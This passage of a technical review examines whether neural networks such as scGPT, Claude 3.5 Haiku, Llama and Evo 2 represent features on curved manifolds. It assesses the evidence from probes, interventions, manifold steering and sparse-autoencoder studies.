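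The triangle defect is the best candidate for evidence of real curvature, but it may not measure curvature. As Kendiukhov describes it, the defect compares the direct distance between two genes with the route through a third. Even on a flat surface, the route through the third corner of a triangle is longer than the direct one, so a large defect could just mean that the three genes are far from lying on a straight line. To measure curvature, a researcher would have to compare the defects with those in flat data that has the same distribution of distances.

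The evidence for loops is also hard to interpret. The first control shuffled each coordinate separately, which destroys the relationships between coordinates, so even a flat but uneven cloud of points could differ from the shuffled data. A tougher control rewired the links between neighbours at random, but this can create many new loops, so the test may have been too strict. The data also failed a test for hyperbolicity, a tree-like shape, though a tree isn't an obvious shape for genes that regulate one another in networks.

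Testing this many hypotheses makes it easy to find impressive results by chance. With 141 independent tests at the usual 5% threshold, about seven would pass even if none of the effects were real. Many more passed, 27 in all, but the tests weren't independent. The agent chose new hypotheses based on earlier results from the same data, and nearly all the later ones built on the triangle defect. At least 15 hypotheses had gains above 0.03 that disappeared under stricter controls.

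The final and strictest audit found a positive signal only in immune tissue, not in either lung dataset. Kendiukhov suggests that immune cells may have more clearly separated gene programmes, or that biologists may have documented immune genes better.

The strongest evidence for shared structure is that distances between pairs of genes in scGPT and Geneformer correlated at 0.75 after alignment. Kendiukhov argues that independently trained models would match this closely only if the geometry reflected real biology. That may be true, but both models learned from gene expression, so both could have placed genes together because they are active in the same cells. The correlation also doesn't show whether the shared shape is flat or curved.

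The blood-cell map came from a similar automated search, which rejected dozens of candidates before finding it. Chance alone probably doesn't explain the map, because its p-value of 0.0005 would stay at or below 0.05 after correction for up to 100 candidates. The later panels also make a lucky pick somewhat less likely. But a small p-value only shows that the map has some relationship to development, and expression data would probably produce such a relationship without scGPT.

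### Geometry that is already in the data

*Simple models outperform single-cell foundation models on downstream benchmarks* (Souza and Mehta, 2026) tests how much a deep network adds beyond the gene expression data. Its basic method ranks the genes within each cell by activity, converts the ranks to standard scores, and compares the result with the average profile of each cell type. Every step except the ranking is linear.

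The first test used labelled cells from one mammal's testis to identify cell types in another's. Its score, F1, is high only if a method finds most cells of each type and makes few false identifications. The simple method averaged 0.679, compared with 0.639 for Geneformer and 0.515 for TranscriptFormer, a larger and more recent model.

On human cells from Tabula Sapiens, however, TranscriptFormer reached 0.911, while Souza and Mehta reached 0.887 after adding gene selection, principal component analysis and a linear classifier. TranscriptFormer did better on 294 of 330 combinations of tissue and cell type. Simple methods therefore come close to the best models, and sometimes beat them, but the title overstates how consistently they win. The comparison didn't include scGPT.

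Souza and Mehta think simple methods do well because the data are already nearly flat. To test this, they applied Isomap, a method for mapping curved data, to human cells at different stages of sperm development. Isomap measures geodesic distances through a nearest-neighbour graph of the cells. These distances had a correlation above 0.9 with straight-line distances, and the Isomap plot looked similar to one made with principal component analysis. By contrast, the correlation was very low for a "Swiss roll", an artificial sheet of points rolled into a spiral.

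A correlation above 0.9 between straight-line and geodesic distances rules out a shape as tightly wound as a Swiss roll, but it doesn't rule out a strong curve. The correlation is 0.98 even on a perfect circle, as noted earlier for calendar dates.

The test also used raw counts of RNA molecules. If the equipment detects twice as many molecules in one of two identical cells, that cell lies twice as far from the origin along the same line. Differences in detection could therefore make the data look straighter than the biological variation is.

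Souza and Mehta did adjust for this in Tabula Sapiens, where the correlation was about 0.8 in four tissues they examined closely and lowest in the ear, at 0.55. They attribute most of the apparent curvature to noise, which is plausible because noise can distort a nearest-neighbour graph. But the noise also makes it hard to tell how flat the data are.

Souza and Mehta provide better evidence that the data already contain the kind of relationships researchers look for in models. They averaged the normalised expression of cells at each stage of sperm development. Successive stages had more similar profiles than distant ones, and the stages were easier to tell apart than in TranscriptFormer's embeddings. Similarity to human cells also fell with evolutionary distance, with a rank correlation of −0.88. These results required neither a neural network nor fitting to a reference scale.

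Cell models differ from language models because their inputs already contain some of the structure being measured. The spelling of "March" does not place it next to "April", so a language model must learn a ring of months during training. A cell's expression profile already resembles those of cells at nearby stages, and a network could preserve much of that arrangement just by passing its input along. A flat map in scGPT is therefore weak evidence that neural networks tend to build flat representations.

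Researchers could find out what scGPT adds by measuring flatness and the match with developmental distance in the expression data and after each layer. The closest existing comparison gives no sign of a large improvement. When Kendiukhov trained small neural networks to classify blood cells, those using raw expression had higher average scores than those using scGPT's embeddings on seven of eight measures. Raw expression also did better when he grouped the cells without labels and compared the groups with the known branches of blood development.

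## Intervention: whether models compute with the curve

A probe can read a quantity from a model's activations even if nothing later in the model depends on that quantity. The measurements of dates, species and cells therefore can't show whether a model uses the geometry researchers found in it. To test that, researchers change the activations while the model runs and see how its output changes. These experiments show that language models use the subspaces that hold curved representations, but it is much less clear whether they use the ripples.

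The three main kinds of intervention are ablation, substitution and steering. Ablation deletes part of an activation, usually by setting its coordinates in some subspace to zero. If the model then gets worse at one task and no worse at others, it needed that subspace for the task. However, ablation also deletes anything else in the subspace, and it can leave an activation unlike any the model normally produces. Substitution replaces part of an activation with its value for a different input, such as 20 characters instead of 42, and tests whether the output changes to match. Steering moves an activation gradually from one value to another, so it also tests the points in between.

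A clear shape in a model's representations does not reliably indicate that the model uses it. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) examines the intermediate quantities in arithmetic, such as partial products, in three language models. Some of these quantities had a shape of their own, while others only inherited one from a quantity they depended on. Interventions affected the model's answers in 41% of cases where the quantity had its own shape and 42% of cases where the shape was inherited.

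### Deleting and replacing the character count

The most complete evidence that a model computes with a curve comes from the line-breaking study by Gurnee and colleagues. One of their prompts has lines of up to 50 characters and stops 42 characters into a line, where the next word should be "aluminum". The word doesn't fit, so Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts a line break with probability 0.79. To do this, it has to count the characters in the current line, infer the maximum line width from earlier lines, and compare the remaining space with the length of the next word.

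The averages for each character count follow a curve through a six-dimensional subspace. The researchers deleted the leading dimensions of this subspace at one early layer and compared the result with deleting a random subspace of the same size. Deleting the character-count subspace made predictions much worse where the next token was a line break, but had little effect elsewhere. They note that such a subspace could also hold other features, but think this is less likely here because the character count is present at most tokens.

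For the substitution, they subtracted the average activation for the true count and added the average for another count c:

$$a_{\text{new}} = a - \mu_{42} + \mu_c$$

They did this at three adjacent early layers and adjusted the previous token's count to match. The new count changed whether the model broke the line, even when they replaced only the six coordinates.

These tests show that Haiku uses the six-dimensional subspace. Because they delete or replace all six dimensions together, they don't show that Haiku depends on the curve's particular shape. The evidence on shape comes from the model's attention heads.

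### Rotating one curve onto another

An attention head brings information from earlier tokens to the current one. It applies one linear map to the current token's activation and another to each earlier token's activation, then gives most weight to the earlier tokens whose mapped activations have the largest inner products with the current token's. Haiku represents the line width at the line breaks and the character count at the current token, so it needs attention to compare them.

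Gurnee and colleagues trained 150 probes for the count and 150 for the width, and compared their directions. In the ordinary activations, the cosine similarity between a count direction and a width direction was at most about 0.25. After the directions passed through the linear maps of one "boundary head", the maximum was close to 1, and occurred where the width was slightly larger than the count. The head therefore attends to the previous line break when the line is nearly full, whatever the line width. A random head in the same layer showed almost no such pattern.

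This comparison wouldn't work if the model stored each quantity as a single number, because the inner product would be proportional to the count times the width. A count of 40 would score 1,600 on a line of 40 characters and 4,000 on a line of 100, even though the longer line has 60 characters left. If the two quantities lie on a circle, the inner product depends on the angle between them, and a rotation can place the product's peak at any chosen distance from the end of the line.

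A plain circle would be enough for a rough comparison. If 150 counts were spaced evenly around a circle, the score would be 98% of its maximum five characters from the peak and 91% ten characters away. Adding ripples, as waves of equal size with two and three cycles per turn, would lower those figures to 90% and 63%, making the comparison more precise. The ripples might not be essential, though, because large weights in the head could also magnify small differences in the score.

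Haiku gets further precision from several boundary heads with different offsets. One of three closely examined heads gives similar outputs when 5 and 17 characters remain, and its output changes most between 0 and 10 characters and between 15 and 20. Of the other two, one responds most between 10 and 20 characters and the other between 5 and 15. Each head's output lies nearly along a straight line, but the sum of the three is a two-dimensional curve with evenly spaced values. Deleting this two-dimensional subspace again mainly affected line breaks, and substituting a different number of remaining characters changed the model's prediction.

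The model builds the character-count curve in much the same way. Each important counting head in its first layer writes along nearly one direction, and the sum of their outputs is curved. Estimating the count from five of these heads gives an R² of 0.93, and using eleven heads from the first two layers raises it to 0.97.

Gurnee and colleagues also tested their account of the attention heads by changing the text. In records of code changes, where "@@" is a delimiter, some of the heads that normally attend to the previous line break attend to "@@" instead. Inserting "@@" into the aluminum prompt disrupted the prediction of a line break. They tried 180 two-character strings, and most had only a moderate effect. The few that substantially disrupted the prediction were mostly related to code, and strings that drew more of the heads' attention tended to disrupt it more. This supports their explanation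 of how the model counts, but it doesn't test whether the ripples matter.

### A nearly flat final decision

The last step in line-breaking needs much less curvature. By about 90% of the way through the model, it represents both the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word at the current token. These representations are only moderately curved and lie in nearly orthogonal subspaces. A linear readout can calculate the difference between the two numbers, which is enough to determine whether the word fits.

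Gurnee and colleagues found that a flat boundary in three dimensions separated real line breaks from other tokens with an AUROC of 0.91. Some errors occur because the model doesn't always predict the next word correctly. They measured this separation without intervening on the model, so the model may not use this boundary to decide whether to break a line.

The two steps differ because of where the model stores the information. In one, the model has to compare count and width across tokens through an inner product, which a single dimension is not enough for. In the other, both numbers are at the same token, so the model can easily subtract one from the other even if both lie on straight lines. A dominant flat part may therefore be enough for some of a model's calculations but not others, even within one task.

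### Steering along a curve

The line-breaking study replaced one count with another. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) also tested what happens between values. The researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and similar questions about months, letters and people's ages.

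They took activations from layer 28 of the model's 32 and reduced them to 64 dimensions with PCA. They then averaged the activations for all questions with the same answer and drew a smooth curve, the activation manifold, exactly through the averages.

They fitted a second curve, the behaviour manifold, to the model's outputs. Each output is a list of probabilities, one for each possible answer and one for everything else. They averaged the lists for each answer and took square roots, so that the straight-line distance between two of the resulting lists is a standard measure of how much the distributions differ. They then drew the curve through these results.

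Distances along the two curves correlated strongly, from 0.89 for months to 0.999 for letters and ages. For ages, straight-line distances between activations correlated with distances along the behaviour curve at only 0.36. Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks* calls the match between the two geometries striking because they "need not align at all".

But for letters and ages, the researchers drew both curves through the answers in their known order. If the 91 ages were scattered at random in 64 dimensions, neighbouring ages would be about equally far apart, so distance along the curve would still increase steadily with age difference. The same would happen on the behaviour curve if each answer mostly had its own probability peak. The correlation would then be close to 1 even if the activations had no sequential shape.

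The steering experiments are better evidence. The researchers moved activations from the average for one answer to the average for another in 50 steps, either in a straight line or along the activation manifold. Along the manifold from Monday to Thursday, the most likely answer changed to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. On straight paths, probability jumped between days that weren't neighbours, and near the middle an unrelated word was sometimes more likely than any day.

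Wurgaft and colleagues measured how unnatural each path was by adding up the distances from the model's outputs to the nearest points on the behaviour manifold. They also ran the experiment in reverse, choosing outputs along the behaviour manifold and searching for activations that would produce them. The last two columns below show how well the activation manifold matched the paths they found and, for comparison, straight paths.

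| Task | Unnaturalness, along the manifold | Unnaturalness, straight | R², path found from outputs | R², straight path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

Steering along the manifold was about 2.8 times more natural on average, but the absolute difference for weekdays is small. A total of 0.93 over 50 steps is about 0.02 per step, or about 98% overlap with natural outputs. Straight steering therefore probably goes wrong only in short stretches around the jumps.

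The method also worked for two-dimensional surfaces. The researchers assigned arbitrary words to the points of a grid and gave the model a long random walk between neighbouring points. Moving along one direction of the fitted surface changed the predicted position along the corresponding grid direction, with little effect on the other direction. On straight paths, the model's predictions again jumped between places.

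These experiments test computation more narrowly than the line-breaking study does. Only a few layers remain after layer 28, so the experiments show that the output depends on how the model represents its answer, but not how the model added four days to Monday. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested such intermediate steps.

### Steering a bell curve and a car

*The Shape of Beliefs* (February 2026) reports that steering Llama 3.2 along a straight path changed the spread of its predictions, which the researchers wanted to preserve. After the model reads about 100 numbers drawn from a normal distribution, its predictions for the next number have roughly that distribution's mean and spread. The researchers moved last-layer activations for a mean of 300 towards those for a mean of 700. On the straight path, the predictions were far too spread out when their mean reached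 500. A curved path fitted through the average activations for intermediate means kept the spread much closer to its original value of 100. A version based on a family of probes also preserved the spread, but only between means of about 300 and 500.

A perfect bell curve wouldn't need a curved path. Its logarithm is proportional to the negative squared distance from the mean, apart from a constant, and

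$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[(x-300)^2 + (x-700)^2\right] = (x-500)^2 + 200^2$$

Averaging the logarithms of two bell curves with the same spread therefore gives, up to a constant, the logarithm of another bell curve with that spread, centred halfway between them. After the last layer, the model only rescales the activation and applies a linear map to get its scores, which are logarithms of the probabilities up to a constant. If those scores followed perfect bell curves and the rescaling had little effect, the straight path would have worked, so the task itself doesn't require the curve. The extra spread must come from the rescaling or from scores that don't follow perfect bell curves, for example because they level off for very unlikely numbers.

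Wurgaft and colleagues also trained a small network to predict the next video frame in mountain car, a simulation in which a car must build up momentum to get out of a valley. The network's image encoder turns each frame into 64 numbers, which trace a curve as the car's position changes. When they steered along this curve from one position to another, the car in the predicted frames moved smoothly up the hill. When they steered along a straight path instead, the car was blurred or in an ambiguous place, and then jumped to its destination.

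The frames are good evidence that the network uses the activations on the curve, but the numbers are much weaker evidence. For this task, the researchers calculated "behaviour" from the encoder's activations rather than the predicted frames, by measuring how close each activation was to the average for every position. This definition nearly guarantees the 0.99 correlation between distances on the activation and behaviour curves. It also nearly guarantees that the search for activations that produced the desired behaviour would return close to the activation curve, as it did.

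Mountain car is a difficult case for the flat-plus-curved claim. The activation curve almost closes on itself, because frames with the car at the left-hand wall have similar activations to frames with it near the goal. Straight-line distances correlated at only 0.06 with distances along the behaviour curve, yet a linear probe recovered the car's position with an R² of about 0.95. This network therefore has a flat part with nearly correct distances, but that part can't be dominant, or straight-line distances would match distances along the behaviour curve much better.

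### Shape or closeness to real activations

Straight steering could fail even on a representation with no ripples, so its failure isn't evidence of them. The weekday averages form a near-circle in the first two principal components, and a circle in a plane is entirely flat by Goodfire's definition. A straight path across the circle still leaves the region where activations normally lie.

Manifold steering also has an advantage that doesn't depend on smooth curvature. Its path from Monday to Thursday passes exactly through the averages for Tuesday and Wednesday, while the straight path uses only the Monday and Thursday averages. It would be fairer to compare the curve with straight steps from each average to the next. If these steps worked as well as the curve, the benefit would come from passing through averages of real activations in the right order. This is a serious possibility for weekdays,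 given Gupta and colleagues' evidence that they are separate states.

Manifold steering changes only the 64 principal components and leaves the rest of the activation intact, while straight steering replaces the whole activation. Some of the difference in naturalness could come from losing the information about the prompt that the rest of the activation carries. Researchers could check this by repeating straight steering within the 64 components.

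Wurgaft and colleagues' own theory makes closeness to real activations the main consideration. They describe manifold steering as the shortest path under a metric of the form

$$G(h) = \frac{1}{\alpha\,\rho(h) + \beta}\, I$$

where ρ(h) is high if natural activations are common near h, α and β are positive constants, and I is the identity matrix, which on its own gives ordinary straight-line distance. Movement is cheap where activations are common and expensive where they are rare. The curve's shape matters in this theory because it shows where activations normally lie.

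Two later studies of steering fit this interpretation. *PersonaManifold* (2026), which steers language models between personas, attributes the incoherent results of straight paths to their passing through regions that contain no observed personas. Where the manifold is nearly flat, the straight and curved paths almost coincide. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) claims only that a model's behaviour changes more smoothly when interventions follow a learned approximation of where the activations lie. It explicitly doesn't claim that a smooth activation manifold exists.

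The reversed experiment is the best evidence that the curve is more than a record of common activations. The search started from a straight path and optimized only for the desired outputs, and the path still moved towards the activation manifold. But those outputs included the intermediate answers, so a path from Monday to Thursday had to pass through activations that produce "Tuesday" and "Wednesday". The search was also limited to the 32 directions in which the task's natural activations vary most. The result shows that following the manifold is a good way to get these outputs in order, but a sequence of separate clusters could explain much of the result.

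deepmanifold, in *Single Token Geometry 04*, a blog post, criticises manifold steering on more conceptual grounds. The author argues that "manifold" is too loosely defined, and that the fitted curves are only traces of the model's computation. When the author asked for a definition on X, Goodfire replied that manifolds are "surfaces that locally resemble Euclidean space". That is the standard informal definition, but it doesn't address whether a curve through seven averages describes anything between them. The author also objects that Wurgaft and colleagues don't explain why activations and behaviour should have matching geometry. The post contains no experiments and promotes the author's own theory, so its main value is in pointing out how much the fitted curves depend on the researchers' choices.

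### Removing only the ripples

To find out whether a model uses ripples, researchers would have to remove them and keep the flat part. No one appears to have published this test. Gurnee and colleagues deleted or replaced whole subspaces, and the steering studies compare a complete curve with a straight line.

The test would be fairly simple for weekdays. Researchers could steer once around the plain circle in the first two principal components and once along the full curve, leaving the rest of the activation unchanged both times. If the outputs were equally natural, the curve's deviations from the circle would add little at that layer.

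For line-breaking, researchers could keep the slowest waves in the character-count curve and replace the faster ones with their averages. If the faster waves separate neighbouring counts, the model should still detect that a line is nearly full, but it should more often break the line a few characters too early or too late. The average loss on line breaks might not show this, so measuring how far off the breaks are would be better. Researchers would also need to restore the activation vector to its original length, because shortening it could itself change the result.

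### What a test in Evo 2 would need

The results on species geometry in Evo 2 described earlier are all measurements. The experiment with misplaced stop codons comes closer to an intervention, because Brixi and colleagues changed the DNA. But it doesn't show that the model gets its information about the genetic code from the ten-dimensional subspace that Goodfire found.

Researchers could test this with the same stop codons. They could give Evo 2 DNA from an ordinary bacterium, replace the ten species coordinates with those of a mycoplasma, in which TGA isn't a stop codon, and check whether the model assigns a higher probability to a TGA in the middle of a gene. They would probably have to make this replacement at every position in the sequence and at several layers, because the surrounding DNA would still indicate the original species.

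If the prediction changed, the model would be using something in the subspace, though perhaps only the broad difference between mycoplasmas and other bacteria. To show that it uses finer evolutionary relationships, researchers would need to swap coordinates between closer relatives and predict smaller changes, such as in codon preferences. They could then keep the ten coordinates fixed and swap only the remaining stable differences between species. If this changed the model's predictions, the model would also be using the part outside the flat subspace, whether that part consists of ripples or of recent branches of the tree.

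## Controlled tests: whether sparse autoencoders recover known manifolds

Most experiments described so far began with a feature researchers already knew, such as the date, the character count or the species. That approach can't find regularities that biologists haven't yet described. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are the standard way to find features without labels, but each entry in an SAE's dictionary is a single direction. Several directions together can reconstruct a curve, but someone looking through the dictionary might not notice that they belong together.

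### Mixtures of known shapes

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, tested SAEs on artificial activations built from known shapes. They used 48 shapes, six versions each of line segments, circles, flat discs, spheres, tori (doughnut surfaces), Möbius strips, helices and Swiss rolls. They placed each shape in its own randomly oriented subspace of a 128-dimensional space and rescaled the shapes so that none dominated. Each activation was the sum of one point from each of four randomly chosen shapes, plus a little noise.

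They then trained SAEs with 512 directions on two million of these sums. Each SAE could use at most k directions for any one activation, and they tried nine values of k from 3 to 25.

The mixture is probably easier to separate than real activations, because its 48 shapes need 126 dimensions in total and fit into the 128 available, whereas language models probably represent many more features than they have dimensions. A segment spans one dimension, a circle or disc two, a torus four, and each of the other shapes three.

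### Capture, shattering and dilution

Suppose one of the shapes is a circle of calendar dates. An SAE could represent it in three ways.

In capture, a small, fixed group of directions describes every date, and only the amounts change from one date to the next. In shattering, each direction is active only in its own part of the year. In dilution, there are many more directions than needed, each is active over a wide range of dates, and these ranges overlap. Several directions are active on every date, and no small group of them covers the whole year.

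Formally, an SAE captures a shape to precision ε if there is a fixed group S of directions such that

$$\Big\lVert x - \sum_{i \in S} z_i(x)\, D_i \Big\rVert \le \varepsilon$$

for every point x on the shape. D_i is a dictionary direction and z_i(x) is how strongly it is active. The group can't have more members than the number of dimensions the shape spans.

This definition is too strict for some shapes, because SAEs of this kind add directions but don't subtract them. Two directions therefore cover less than half of a circle centred on zero. A whole circle needs at least three, or four if they point north, south, east and west. Bhalla and colleagues scored how well an SAE captured a shape by choosing the few directions that best matched it and measuring how much of its variance they reproduced. They allowed up to two more directions than the definition does, which is enough for a circle.

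### How the budget changes the outcome

The SAE captured the shapes best at a budget of about four. With a smaller budget, it shattered them. As the budget grew past four, more redundant directions were active at each point, and the SAE moved into dilution. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* describes dilution as conceptually between shattering and capture, but in the benchmark it appeared at the largest budgets.

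A best budget of four is surprising because four shapes span 10.5 dimensions on average, so an SAE would usually need about ten active directions to capture them all. Four is also the number of shapes in each mixture. The paper also found that directions formed the cleanest groups, one for each shape, at budgets of about 8 to 16, which fits the estimate of ten better. Either way, the best budget depends on how many features are active at once and how many dimensions each one spans, and nobody knows these numbers for a real model.

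Bhalla and colleagues also prove that good reconstruction guarantees capture if the dictionary contains k directions that span the shape and every pair of directions in the dictionary has a cosine similarity below 1/(2k − 1). Here k is the shape's dimension, not the budget. The proof replaces the SAE's trained encoder with an idealised search for the best directions. For the six-dimensional curve that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to count characters, the limit would be 1/11, or about 0.09. Ripples add dimensions, which makes the condition harder to meet.

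We can learn little about ripples from the benchmark. Its closest example of a mostly flat shape with small deviations is the narrowest Möbius strip, which is almost a circle. The strip's third dimension holds less than 1% of its variance, so the score would barely change if an SAE left that dimension out.

### Putting the pieces back together

If an SAE breaks up a curve, researchers can try to recover it by finding which directions belong together. Bhalla and colleagues did this without using the true shapes. They recorded only whether each direction was active (s_i = 1) or inactive (s_i = −1), and fitted an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets:

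$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\, s_i s_j + \sum_i h_i s_i\Big)$$

The term h_i accounts for how often direction i is active overall. The coupling J_ij describes how directions i and j are related after accounting for all the others. It is positive if they tend to be active together and negative if they tend to exclude each other. Within a group, capture should produce mostly positive couplings, shattering should produce mostly negative ones, and dilution should produce a mixture.

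The researchers grouped directions with strong positive or negative couplings, then checked whether a few principal components explained most of each group's activity, as they should for a low-dimensional shape. On the artificial data, the groups matched the true shapes and reproduced their form, even when the SAE hadn't captured them.

The signs of the couplings don't always show which of the three outcomes occurred. The north, south, east and west directions describe a circle compactly, but north and south are never active together, so their coupling would be negative and the compact description could be mistaken for dilution.

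### SAEs trained on a language model

Bhalla and colleagues found dilution in Llama 3.1 8B. They trained SAEs of five designs on layer 19, with dictionaries of 32,768 or 65,536 directions, and examined curves for features such as colour, temperature, age, weekday and year. Reconstructions of the curves kept improving as they added directions, well beyond the number of dimensions each curve spans. This result is an average over features and SAE designs, so some SAEs may still capture some curves.

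When the inputs were years, some directions were active once every ten years, following the last digit, while others followed the decade. The last-digit directions may reflect spelling more than time, because Llama 3.1 splits "1995" into the tokens "199" and "5", and the researchers used the activation at the last token.

Individual directions matched poorly from one SAE to another, but the SAEs' responses to points on a particular curve matched closely. This suggests that the curve is more stable than the directions that cover it.

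When Bhalla and colleagues applied the grouping method to Llama, it recovered the curves for temperature, colour and political bias. It also found a curve they hadn't looked for, which tracks how uncertain or imprecise a scientific measurement is. The couplings identified related directions better than cosine similarity, which Engels and colleagues had used for grouping, but that comparison involved only nine directions, three each for colours, days and temperature. Bhalla and colleagues consider grouping unreliable when directions respond to several things at once, and they call it "a workaround, not a solution".

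Ripples could also be lost before any grouping starts. The SAEs in the main analysis explained at least 85% of the variance in Llama's activations, and most explained less than 90%. A ripple that accounts for 2% of one feature's variance could easily be in the part they did not reconstruct.

### A rhyme hidden among word fragments

An example from Goodfire shows how labels for individual directions can miss what a curve represents. A language model's activations for words that rhyme to varying degrees with "-ore" lie along a curve, which runs from perfect rhymes such as "door", through "car", to poor rhymes such as "wire".

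Reconstructing this curve takes 23 SAE directions. Automatic labels for 18 of them refer to words or parts of words, such as "Hor", "Port", "import-" and "morph". The other five labels refer to unrelated things, including right triangles and the boundaries between XML tags, and none of the 23 refers to rhyme or sound.

The labels are more informative as a group, because 17 of the 18 contain the letters "or". But nobody would read these 23 labels together without already knowing the directions were related, and the shared letters still wouldn't explain why "wire" is on the curve.

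Automatic labelling may be part of the problem. T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms* found that automatic labels often fail to describe what SAE features do when models count characters. By contrast, the labels "Cold weather and its effects" and "Extreme heat and its effects on activities and environments" on Llama's temperature curve make it easy to guess what lies between them.

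### Two descriptions of one object

Gurnee and colleagues argue that dictionary features and curves are two descriptions of the same object. In their study of line-breaking, the ten character-count features reconstructed the curve closely, with slight kinks near each feature's direction. A reader can describe the model's estimate of the character count by listing which features are active or by giving a position on the curve.

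A description in terms of features gives a person more to keep track of than one in terms of curves. If the line width also had ten features, comparing it with the character count would involve 100 pairs of features. With curves, the same comparison is a rotation of one curve onto the other. A list of features can be correct but include unnecessary detail that makes a simple calculation look complicated, which Gurnee and colleagues call a "complexity tax".

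But they wouldn't have found the curve without the features. They began with probes and made little progress, partly because they didn't know that the model tracked line width and character count separately. The SAE-like dictionary gave them dozens of features that seemed vaguely related to line breaks, which they could tell apart only after testing them on text with known line widths. They could then draw the curve because they knew which quantity to plot it against, which nobody knows for an unknown feature in a scientific model. The researchers call for methods that find curves without supervision, and the grouping by Bhalla and colleagues is one attempt.

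### Larger dictionaries may not help

Michaud and colleagues asked what happens to curves as SAEs get larger. They assumed that an SAE uses each additional direction wherever it reduces the total error most. A simple feature needs only one direction, but a common curve can keep using more, because the SAE fits the curve more closely when each direction covers a narrower patch of it. Rarer features may then go undiscovered. In one simulation where the most common feature was a curve and all the others were simple, an SAE with 100 million directions found only 3 million features.

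Their theory makes this more precise for a case where every feature is a manifold. Suppose the i-th most common feature occurs with a frequency proportional to i^−(1+α), and n directions reduce the error on a feature to n^−β. If β is smaller than α, the number of features that an SAE with N directions discovers grows as

$$D(N) \propto N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

SAEs trained on the surfaces of spheres with six to eight dimensions gave an estimate of about 0.05 for β. The activity of SAEs for Google's Gemma models suggested an α of roughly 0.5 to 0.7, although that estimate is speculative. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, a dictionary ten times as large would find only about five times as many features.

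This may be too pessimistic, because every point on those spheres had the same intensity. When Michaud and colleagues let intensity vary, SAEs stopped benefiting from more directions after about two per dimension, one pointing each way. Real features do vary in intensity, as Engels and colleagues found for weekdays and months. Michaud and colleagues consider this variation the strongest argument against their concern, but they don't know which case applies to real SAEs, or how ripples would change the result.

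Bhalla and colleagues' results in Llama suggest that real SAEs don't learn such a compact solution. But the dilution is also much milder than it would be if one curve took up most of a dictionary. Their benchmark could help explain the difference by comparing discs, where intensity varies, with circles, where it is constant. If SAEs capture discs much better than circles, intensity probably matters.

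### Features reported for Evo 2

Goodfire's *Interpreting Evo 2* describes an SAE trained on layer 26 of the 7-billion-parameter Evo 2 model, using DNA from bacteria and more complex organisms. Some of its features are active in DNA that codes for proteins, and others in genes for RNA molecules that help build proteins. Others are active in viral DNA inside bacterial genomes, or in the parts of a gene that code for helices or sheets in the folded protein. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* also reports features for the boundaries between coding and non-coding parts of genes, and for the sites where regulatory proteins bind.

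Goodfire checked many of these features against existing annotations using F1, the score that Souza and Mehta also used for cell types. Arc Institute's *Evo Mechanistic Interpretability Visualizer* shows leading features, ranked by how well they classify known concepts, across 100 bacterial genomes.

This method favours yes-or-no properties, such as whether a position in a genome is inside a coding sequence. GC content varies continuously, so a direction that covers only part of its range would match no standard annotation and rank low. The published features are therefore good evidence that Evo 2 represents these biological categories, but they don't show how much of the model's representation is curved.

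### An atlas of two single-cell models

In *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, Kendiukhov (2026) trained SAEs on every layer of Geneformer and scGPT, producing an atlas of 82,525 features for Geneformer and 24,527 for scGPT.

These totals mostly reflect the size of the dictionaries. Geneformer has 18 layers with 4,608 dictionary directions each, or 82,944 in total, and nearly all of them were active. Each layer has its own dictionary and its own 1,152 dimensions, so the ratio of directions to dimensions is about four, which Kendiukhov chose before training. He takes the total as evidence that the model packs at least 82,525 concepts into 1,152 dimensions, but that ratio of more than 70 counts the directions in all 18 layers and the dimensions of only one.

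The features do contain biological information. About 52% of Geneformer's features and 31% of scGPT's matched at least one entry in five databases of gene functions and interactions. When Kendiukhov switched off 50 well-annotated Geneformer features one at a time, the typical feature affected predictions for its own genes 2.36 times as much as predictions for other genes. In scGPT the ratio was about 1, possibly because he had to use placeholder expression values.

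One study found little evidence that Geneformer represents which genes control which others. It used data from cells in which researchers had reduced the activity of one gene. Of 100 such changes, 92 altered at least one SAE feature. The genes tested included those for 48 transcription factors, proteins that turn other genes up or down. The altered features matched the genes that the factor is known to regulate in only three of these 48 cases. With an SAE trained on more types of tissue, the number rose to five.

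Kendiukhov concludes that the limit is Geneformer itself, not the SAE's training data. The numbers are low, and they may be even weaker evidence than they look, because the three factors and the five do not overlap. If each test had a 5% chance of a false positive, two or three of the 48 would pass by chance.

But training a second SAE of the same kind doesn't rule out a problem with SAEs. If Geneformer represents the effect of a transcription factor as a small movement along a curve, an SAE in dilution would spread that movement over many features, each of which might change too little to pass Kendiukhov's threshold. On average, only 2.5 features passed it for each altered gene, which leaves little to compare with a list of targets. He also ran this test only on Geneformer, so it doesn't support the same conclusion about scGPT.

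### What a curved feature would look like in an atlas

A curved feature would probably appear in the atlas as several entries with narrow and seemingly unrelated labels. Suppose Geneformer represented red blood cell development as a curve. One direction might be most active in early cells and have a label about cell division, and another might be most active in late cells and have one about haemoglobin. Other directions would peak at intermediate stages, and neighbouring directions would be active in some of the same cells.

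The atlas's existing summaries could easily miss such a group. Kendiukhov reports that the dictionary directions are almost orthogonal on average and that a two-dimensional map of them shows no structure. But 4,608 directions form 10.6 million pairs, and ten directions covering a curve would form only 45 of them, so the average would hardly change even if all ten were close together.

He also reports that 99.8% of Geneformer's features are invisible to a standard linear method similar to PCA. He counted a feature as visible only if its cosine similarity with one of the method's top 50 axes was above 0.7. A direction spread evenly over three of these axes has a similarity of 0.58 with each, so it would count as invisible even though it lies within the space they span. The directions that cover a flat part could fail this test for the same reason.

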